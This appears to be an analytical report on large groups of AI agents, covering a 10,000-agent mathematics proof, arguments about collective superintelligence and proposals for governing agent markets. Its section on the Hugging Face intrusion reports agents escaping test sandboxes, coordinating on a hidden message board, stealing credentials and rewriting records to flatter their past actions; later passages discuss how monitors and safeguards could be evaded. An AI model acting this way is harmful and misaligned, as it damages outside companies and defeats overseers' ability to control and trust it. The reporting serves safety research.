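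The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Under statements C and D, the motion can break down in those two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. The result does not settle whether the motion can also break down without an outside force.

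The work began on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Since 28 August they had been training a new internal model that was much better at mathematics than earlier ones. They set it to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other well-known questions. The model ran as many agents at once, each able to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B and others on C and D.

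The agents also tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler question for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force. The result surprised OpenAI, which moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

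OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed these on to other groups. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the team to a bumble bee carrying pollen between flowers. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

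Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they evidently did most of their work between messages. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, at most about 5% of the pairs ever communicated directly. This limited the overhead of pairwise exchanges, which in Gunther's formula eventually makes large groups slower than small ones.

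OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The new model's actual running cost may be quite different.

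The 10,000 agents were not a swarm in the strict sense, because people chose the versions of the problem, moved agents from one problem to another and carried ideas between groups. In actor terms, agents in different groups were not acquaintances, so ideas could pass between groups only through the researchers and Codex. Rosenberg's linked chat rooms have a similar structure, except that AI messengers carry ideas between the rooms. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the agents within a group divided their work, so it is unclear how centralised each group was.

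### Where the ideas came from

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a new solution that has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one, which the Millennium problem does not allow. By 2023 the pair had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

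Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took that step for the Euler equations before OpenAI's run began. They collaborated privately, using AI models from several companies. After slow progress for most of the previous year, they had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They announced their result about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own, and said they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

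Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of this approach from rumours about his work with Alpöge, and whether the drafts the two had put into Codex had helped to train its model. If the drafts had, the pair would deserve some of the credit for what the 10,000 agents appeared to achieve. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company went further a day later, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough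 but not the earlier part of the pair's project.

OpenAI's Euler proof concerns a fluid with no outside force, which is a different result from the pair's, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the agents had reached it by totally different means. The Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different. Both descriptions could be accurate if the proofs share the general strategy of adding a carefully designed force but differ in how they construct it. Both teams could also have got that strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

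The rumour may have helped even if no mathematics leaked. Willison compares this with computer security, where news that a program has a flaw can be enough for somebody else's agents to find it. A mathematician who knows that a problem has been solved can justify spending millions of dollars on it. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, but it still prompted the attempt.

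By OpenAI's own account, the agents completed a step that human experts had identified but not managed, though they built on a newly found Euler solution and people relayed ideas between groups. The result is still remarkable, and it puts the group ahead of the best human performance on one problem, but collective superintelligence requires such a lead across many domains.

### What ten thousand agents added

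OpenAI attributes its decision to attempt the problems partly to a "step change" in the model's performance. It has not published a run in which the same model attempted Navier–Stokes with one agent or with a hundred, so there is no control group. The closest comparison is the Euler result, in which nearly 100 agents solved a different famous problem in about two days. The larger group that worked on Navier–Stokes also had the Euler solution, a better version of the model and help from the researchers. Nobody can separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having a hundred times as many agents.

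Using many agents saved time. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do at most 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent at the same speed about a hundred years. If the work divided perfectly, a hundred agents could have done it in about a year and a thousand in about 37 days. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, make the general point that a chain of thought is serial, so waiting for it to finish eventually becomes the bottleneck. One agent with the same total computation is therefore not always a practical alternative.

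These figures are for equal amounts of work, and it is unclear how much of that work was necessary. Some groups were trying to prove statements A and B, which did not contribute directly to the answer. Others may have repeated each other's failures. Because groups were assigned to opposite answers, at least some of them were attempting something provable from the start, but fewer agents could also have covered all four statements. The discovery may have required 10,000 agents to exchange partial results, or one group in a hundred may have had the right idea while the rest made little difference.

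A series of runs with different amounts of computation would help to answer this. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that researchers should judge models, and methods that use many agents, by a curve of performance against computation, because a single score doesn't show how much the result depends on the amount of computation. The shape of the curve varies with the method. For example, the Stanford slides show that voting among repeated answers raised the score of Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the gain levelled off before 100 answers. For Navier–Stokes, only one point on the curve is public.

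Other AI proofs from 2026 used quite different arrangements.

| Result | Who or what worked on it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Euler singularity with a smooth force (August) | Two mathematicians using several AI models | Guidance throughout |
| Euler singularity without a force (September) | Nearly 100 agents | The choice of problem and the prompts |
| Navier–Stokes singularity (September) | About 10,000 agents | Versions of the problem and ideas from other groups |
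| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (September) | Dozens of agents | Direction by one researcher, and a known proof |
| Solutions or progress on 372 problems (October) | An unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly a single prompt for each problem |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | One mathematician and Claude | Guidance until near the end |

In January, systems from OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic had together solved another of Erdős's problems. Metz reports that some mathematicians pointed out that the solution was not very different from earlier human work, though some later AI solutions were more impressive. Neither article gives the number of agents behind these results, so the results cannot serve as a control group. But they show that models were solving long-standing problems before the Navier–Stokes run, which makes it more plausible that much of that run's success came from the model.

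Translating a finished proof into Lean should suit a large group of agents, because a long proof consists of many smaller results. Once one of these has been stated precisely in Lean, one agent can prove it while another uses it elsewhere, and Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Controlled experiments find that extra agents are useful when work can be divided and checked this well. Finding a new proof is harder to divide, because at first nobody knows what the smaller results are.

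Researchers also disagree about how much the organisation of such groups contributes to their results. Giansiracusa (2026) argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can do together. Sergey Edunov praised the orchestration behind another multi-agent result, Anthropic's design of proteins that bind to chosen targets, but credited the result mainly to the underlying models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*. When the interviewers put this view to the AI lab Inherent, its researchers described a system in which a fairly small model acts as the scientist and hands the programming to a much larger one. If that works well, the division of roles matters, but measuring how much would require giving the larger model the whole task with the same budget.

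Selective publication also makes the reports harder to interpret. OpenAI's September effort used 170 billion tokens, more than half the total, on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and Euler was the only one of these on which OpenAI announced a success. The problems included the five other Millennium problems then open, although OpenAI moved agents away from them after the Euler result. It did not name all the other problems, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Other companies may have run thousands of agents for a week and found nothing, and they would have little reason to announce it. Suppose 20 such efforts each have a 10% chance of a major discovery. On average two will succeed, and if only the successes are published, large groups of agents will seem to succeed every time.

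### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately inside closed test environments, but many of them found a way to communicate with each other, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Much of what is known about the agents' cooperation comes from an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the period from 7 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the investigation's main figures. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly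 over six days. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, or nearly 60 per agent. The agents were trying to get past the hacking test.

The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials for its cloud services, according to CyberScoop. Before METR's investigation, people believed that only one or two agents were involved, so the damage evidently looked like something very few capable agents could do. METR found that hundreds took part, but this does not establish that the attack needed that many.

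Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the agents had been trying to complete their tests. OpenAI also found that warning signs had appeared weeks earlier, and that training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, since agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the research model was the main driver. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities.

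This makes it hard to attribute the cooperation only to the number of agents. A model that has learned to persist, collaborate and exploit its surroundings brings those habits into any group. The group still mattered, because agents could use each other's discoveries. In a separate test, another OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. It didn't need any contact with those agents, much as an ant can follow a trail without meeting the ants that made it.

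Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, discusses the later discovery of another message board used by OpenAI's agents. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects agents to become more likely to create their own means of communication and form unplanned collectives as they become more capable. He worries that communication will make it easier for them to develop goals that their developers did not intend. The two incidents support his prediction about communication and collectives better than his worry about goals, since OpenAI traced the July attack to the goal of passing the test, which OpenAI itself had set.

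As with Navier–Stokes, the company controlled much of the evidence. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed after OpenAI and two outside groups published their reports. An attack on another company is harder to keep private than a failed proof attempt, but unplanned cooperation that stays inside a test environment may never become public.

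### Swarm or tribe

News reports called the agents a swarm. baronca's essay *AI*, subtitled "the swarm is here", explains the incident without assuming that the agents shared a consciousness or had a leader. The agents had an objective, useful abilities, an environment with openings and a way to pass on information. No agent needed a complete picture of the operation, because each could use the discoveries that others posted on the message board.

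Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe. He uses "swarm" for a group whose members each respond to their neighbours, like birds in a flock, and "tribe" for a group held together by common knowledge. He thinks human groups developed this common knowledge in stages, first by imitating peers, then by emulating admired members and making sacrifices for the group, and finally by maintaining institutions that outlast any one member.

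Morris finds all of these stages in the July records. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, asked for help on a board that other agents could see. About 50 agents had left messages there within hours, and 1,200 had gathered within days. They agreed on commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. They discussed whether an agent should spend its own computing budget on a risky experiment that would help only the others, and some agents did this after one argued that they had "nothing left to lose". When impostors began posting false messages, the agents introduced identity badges. They also considered how people would judge them later, and rewrote records to make their past actions look better.

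These details distinguish the agents from ants, which cannot invent a command or a badge, or check whether a trail they are following is genuine. Morris points out that a few compromised members can lead a swarm astray, while a group that checks identities is harder to mislead. Anyone trying to stop a group of agents by planting false messages would therefore need to know whether its members check identities.

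But the two descriptions are compatible. Morris describes no central controller, and the first messages were a form of stigmergy, like an ant's trail. The board later became less local, because any agent that found it could read messages from distant agents. Morris also counts Microsoft's AutoGen and Claude's research agents as swarms, although groups built with such tools often have a coordinating agent. By the usual definition, the Hugging Face attackers were closer to a swarm than those groups.

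His claim that tribal behaviour "emerged spontaneously", in the same steps as in human evolution, is weaker. Early humans had no institutions to copy, but language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of committees, passwords and appeals to sacrifice. The main model had also been trained in collaboration. It is less surprising for such agents to set up identity badges within days than for a species without writing to do so at all. The agents may have been applying what they already knew about organisations, which is a real ability but is different from evolving a culture from scratch.

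Morris also infers from the agents' written reasoning that they were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. Newport describes a simpler process in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and adds a summary of the result to the next prompt. If the summary includes messages from a group, the model will probably write about "we" and plan for the group. That text can affect what the agents do, so it matters for safety, but it is weak evidence that they experience anything. This loop may also explain why a board would be so useful, since each prompt can hold only a limited amount of information before it becomes cluttered, and a board can keep what an agent's summary has dropped.

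The incident is a poor test of whether intelligence can emerge from simple parts, because every agent could read, program and plan before it met another. Simple agents such as ants could not have planned an attack by leaving 70,000 marks on the same board. To find out what cooperation added for capable agents, OpenAI could repeat the tests in a secure environment with and without the board, using the same model and total computation. It could then replace the model with one that had no training in collaboration, to see whether the commands and badges still appeared.

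## Models and arguments about scaling to superintelligence

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents, but the boldest forecasts involve millions or billions. Nobody has observed a group that large, so arguments about what it could do rely on human history, extrapolation from smaller experiments, and economic models of research.

### Growing like a city

Evans and colleagues make the broadest case for the collective route. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, as billions of people interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents. They consider the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one machine keeps improving itself until it far exceeds humanity, "almost certainly wrong".

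Evans and colleagues start from the premise that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. They write that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

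The premise holds best for the last 5,000 years, in which brains have hardly changed but societies have learned to do far more. It is weaker for primates. Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which says that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, but a larger brain is an improvement in the individual, even if society caused it. The link between group size and brain size is also disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

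The scribe is also an easy baseline for a whole institution to beat. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). By Bostrom's definition it has not, because a superintelligence must outperform existing societies. History shows that collectives can outdo individuals, but not that a new kind of collective would vastly outdo today's societies.

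The evidence from AI is thinner. It is mainly debate-like reasoning inside single models, which does not show what more agents would add. Evans and colleagues also mention OpenClaw, software for running persistent agents, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, but they report no problem that agents solved better by interacting there. Their stronger point is that groups designed using social science might do better than those in today's experiments. Social scientists have spent a century studying how size, hierarchy and the division of roles affect a team, and AI developers have used little of this work.

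The historical argument also depends on AI having the same reasons as people to rely on groups. People live briefly, talk slowly and cannot copy what they know into another person's head. Genewein and colleagues list ways that software avoids these limits, such as taking in several books in seconds, holding far more in memory, and copying itself along with everything it has learned. These advantages make large groups easier to run, but they also make a single large system more useful. A language model trained on much of the written record already holds knowledge that used to be scattered among thousands of specialists. Organisation was the main route to progress when nobody could improve the members of a group, but it need not be for AI, because developers can improve both the individual systems and the way they are organised.

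Real cities suggest how much growth of this kind might add. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that a US urban area with twice the population of another typically produces about 2.4 times as many patents, or 20% more per person. If that pattern continued, an area with a thousand times the population would produce about six and a half times as many patents per person. Part of the gain probably comes from inventors moving to big cities. If a collective grew like a city, its productivity per member would rise gradually with its size.

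In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) put the conclusion more cautiously in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, writing that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't rule out a single powerful system and only requires the society to outperform its best member.

### Collective stupidity

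The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and gives as examples the public debate about AI and the falling return on investment in academic science. He then imagines that the two forces are now in balance. In that case, an earlier surplus of collective intelligence would have brought humanity to its present knowledge, which AI has absorbed, but neither people nor agents could get much further. He says nobody knows whether this is true, and he would like researchers to find out before going ahead.

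Collective stupidity is real. Silent groups of people did worse than individuals at moving a T-shaped load through a maze, and debating copies of a language model often all agreed on a wrong answer. The falling return on science is weaker evidence, because people may have made the easier discoveries first, which would slow down a lone genius too. The idea of a limit at the present state of knowledge has also held up poorly, at least for mathematics, since AI agents proved the Navier–Stokes result six months after Holme wrote.

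Holme's advice about method is better than his scenario. He recommends that researchers stop arguing from analogies with human society, as he admits he does himself, because commercial pressure may soon make groups of agents quite unlike human ones. He also warns against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people who stand to gain from it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all belong to a research team at Google. Their argument may still be right, but their affiliation is a reason to ask for experiments.

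### Millions of copies of a human-level system

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. They multiply these factors to get about eleven, which they round down to ten. If the number of AI instances that developers can run grew tenfold a year for ten years, there could be ten billion instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

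Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall about fourfold a year. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote tokens worth $6.5 million at public prices. After ten years at that rate, the same work would cost about six dollars. Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for this sort of work becoming cheap and widely available. They acknowledge that trends may slow, that better models may need more computation per copy, and that developers may use much of their computation for research rather than for running agents.

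Genewein and colleagues then consider what would happen if each copy of an AI stayed at roughly human level while the number of copies grew. The copies could organise themselves through a market, in which agents bid for work and prices carry information, or under central direction. Human organisations need many layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. The researchers think the main question is which tasks such groups could do, not whether they could become superhuman at any.

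The chief executive would still have to deal with a million replies. It could divide the reading among copies of itself, but the copies would then have to agree with each other, so part of the coordination problem would remain.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier". Models learn from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. The researchers suggest that large groups could become superintelligent even if this barrier kept each member near human level. That is plausible for work that needs only existing concepts. But if no copy can form a new concept, it is unclear why a million copies together could. Human societies have formed fundamentally new concepts, but some of their members could do so individually.

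Google DeepMind has continued to publish on the subject. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and AI that improves itself. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that economic change also depends on agents passing certain thresholds of coordination, which tests of one AI at a time miss.

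### Faster or more intelligent

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) distinguishes speed, or getting through many problems sooner, from intelligence, or solving harder problems. More agents can increase speed, but he writes that the gains in intelligence often shrink "incredibly quickly and may even saturate". He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems.

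Naam supports this with two charts comparing the gains that groups of agents showed on harder problems in experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. One chart stops at 100 agents, where the measured gains are well below the assumed ones. The other extends the curves to a billion agents, where the gap grows to orders of magnitude.

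A hypothetical example shows how much of such a gap can come from extrapolating the curves. Suppose one group's performance grows with the square root of the number of agents and another's grows with the logarithm, so every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to the second group's performance.

| Agents | Gain on the square-root curve | Gain on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
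| 100 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 14,600 | 9 |

The curves differ by a factor of two at 100 agents and by a factor of 1,600 at a billion. A few noisy measurements of small groups might fit either curve. The chart that stops at 100 agents is much better evidence than the one that goes to a billion, because nobody has any data for groups that large. If the measurements are test scores, they must also level off near 100%, however capable the group becomes. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the curves may change.

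Naam's figures on AI research come from an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but its researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If that relationship were steady, each doubling of tokens would add about 7% to the number of experiments. Naam also tentatively estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The token figures don't isolate the effect of running agents in parallel. The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, and a shortage of chips could have limited their number no matter how many agents were available to plan them.

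Naam's distinction is useful but less clear-cut for research than for a test, because faster research can eventually produce a more intelligent model. AI research includes many problems that agents can already solve, such as fixing code and tuning settings. If a thousand agents solve these sooner, a better model arrives sooner, and that model may solve the harder problems. The exception is research that cannot advance without a new idea. Naam says the harder question is whether groups of agents can supply the conceptual breakthroughs that a self-sustaining loop might need.

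In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought AI would easily produce many ideas, but that telling good ones from bad ones would be the bottleneck. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. A million agents would produce more of these important ideas, but the extra ideas would be wasted if the agents had to test them all to find the best.

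Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, found the argument interesting but was not sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily and impressively. If he is right, superintelligence could arrive whether or not large groups scale well. But it would then owe more to the quality of the members than to their number, so his reply does not defend the collective route. The effects of quality and number are hard to separate in practice, because a better model may also be better at dividing work.

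Naam would change his mind if agents found ways to divide hard problems so that the gains shrank more slowly. He proposes measures to track this. He treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment and has published predictions about it.

### How much research can happen at once

Naam extrapolates from experiments with agents, while Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, starts from the standard theory of growth. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell argues that this theory leaves out a limit on how many researchers can be useful at the same time.

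A common form of the standard model, applied to AI research, is

g = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of AI algorithms, g is the rate at which A grows, R is the amount of research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and is usually less than one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

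If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Each added researcher contributes less, but there is no limit to how fast progress can get with enough of them. Trammell finds this implausible. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory would not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

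He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. A simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once is one example, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another. If P is the amount of research that such technology can put to use at one time, the amount that counts is whichever is smaller, R or P:

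g = c × min(R, P)^λ / A^β

If today's methods can use at most a hundred times as many researchers, then even a million times as many will make progress only ten times as fast. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on the speedup of a job with a fixed serial part, but in Trammell's model the limit can rise as technology improves.

This matters most once AI does all the research. Suppose that, with a fixed number of chips, doubling the quality of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so that R grows in step with A. In the standard model, progress then speeds itself up whenever λ is greater than β. Economists can use historical data to check whether it is. When growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of algorithm quality, so if quality has grown faster than input, λ must be greater than β.

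With the added limit, the growth rate of P also matters. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 0.25, and suppose algorithm quality now doubles every year. The table shows what happens once algorithms have become 10,000 times as good and the chips can run 10,000 times as many researchers.

| How many times as many researchers the technology can use | Speed of progress, compared with now | Time for quality to double |
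|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4 months |
| 100 | 1 | 1 year |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3 years |

The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell describes: an explosion as fast as in the standard model, a slower explosion, and steady exponential growth. In the last row, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than useful research effort, so progress slows. The number of AI researchers is the same in every row.

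Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot happen all at once. Training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers must also avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out over promising directions. They could not avoid this coordination by trying every possible model, because even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model were a single 0 or 1, storing all the possible models would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

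Copies of one model also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to modify than a brain. He also notes that copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the limit.

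Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He argues that nobody can forecast its timing without knowing how fast P grows, and that researchers have hardly studied this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to make a small language model train more efficiently. The group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work would give an estimate of P, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily P can rise. Until somebody runs such tests, the model lacks an estimate of P. Trammell notes that it also leaves out other ways AI could speed up research, such as better judgement in each agent.

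Research faces a different limit while people still do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when computation is unlimited but AI can do only a share α of the tasks:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

When AI can do only some research tasks, the ceiling on research capacity depends on σ, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another and is below one here. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited computation raises research capacity to 100 times what people could do alone. At 99%, the ceiling is 10,000 times. If no task can make up for another, σ is zero and the ceilings are only 10 and 100 times, the same as Amdahl's law gives for jobs that are 10% and 1% serial. Even a billion agents could not exceed these ceilings. The ceilings disappear when AI can do every task, although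 Trammell's limit can still apply.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect general intelligence to appear first as a patchwork of narrower agents. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Demand then supports many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. Standard protocols that let agents find and use each other make this network easier to build. A collective can be dangerous without being superintelligent, and if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the measures for keeping it safe.

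Developers would find such a system hard to detect by testing one model at a time. Suppose one agent can find flaws in a bank's software but cannot write programs, another can write programs but doesn't know the flaws, and a third has access to the bank's network but can do neither. Each would fail a test of whether it could rob the bank, and a developer might reasonably release all three. The danger comes from connecting them, which may happen only after the tests and may involve agents from different companies. People could also be part of the system if the agents hired them for narrow jobs that software could not do.

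The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument, since the agents cooperated although they were supposed to work separately. But each agent was already a capable hacker, so the incident does not show that general ability can arise from narrow parts. Single models have also become much more capable since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues noted that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This makes it less likely that a patchwork would reach general intelligence long before a single model. Tomašev and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that their safeguards would also be useful for groups of agents that are each generally intelligent.

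It is also unclear what a monitor should look for. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves within its own formal framework that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which tasks count and how much. Suppose a network succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 40% of laboratory tasks. If office tasks make up 80% of the test, it scores 84%. If they make up 20%, it scores 51%. With a threshold of 70%, the network would count as an AGI on the first test but not on the second. For safety purposes, a monitor can instead check whether the network can do particular dangerous things, such as breaking into a bank, without deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

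### Institutions for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade services in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation through liability law, insurance and international agreements. The market would connect to the open internet only through monitored channels. Each agent would have a permanent digital identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would put down a deposit, and it would lose the money if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly rose, as they do on stock exchanges.

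Prices would also discourage agents from harming each other in smaller ways. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material makes it slower and less accurate for everyone. The proposal would charge agents a high fee for adding text that was 95% redundant and a low fee for adding new, verifiable information.

The paper's main argument for this approach is that a group may be easier to govern than a single mind, because its members have to exchange messages and overseers can read them. Reading messages is easier than interpreting the inside of a large neural network. But overseers can miss coordination if agents open a hidden channel, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, or if they coordinate without messages. For example, Tomašev and colleagues mention research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market.

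The layers also have to fail independently. If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all four share, about one in 20 gets through. Shared blind spots are likely if the trading agents, the monitors and the AI judges are all copies of one model.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The market is useful only if agents can affect the real world, but any channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. Safety checks take time and computation, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that skip them. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so the paper recommends keeping some thresholds secret. Human reviewers could face more requests than they can read. Central bodies would have to run the identity register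 and the monitoring, and anyone who captured those bodies, including a group of agents, could turn the safeguards off or use them against others.

Evans and colleagues have a similar proposal, which they call institutional alignment. Developers now train models largely on human judgements of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies do not depend on everybody being virtuous. A court, for example, can function because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them. Agents would need similar roles and rules, and some would check others. An AI at a labour department might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one in the courts might review risk assessments made by an AI in another branch of government.

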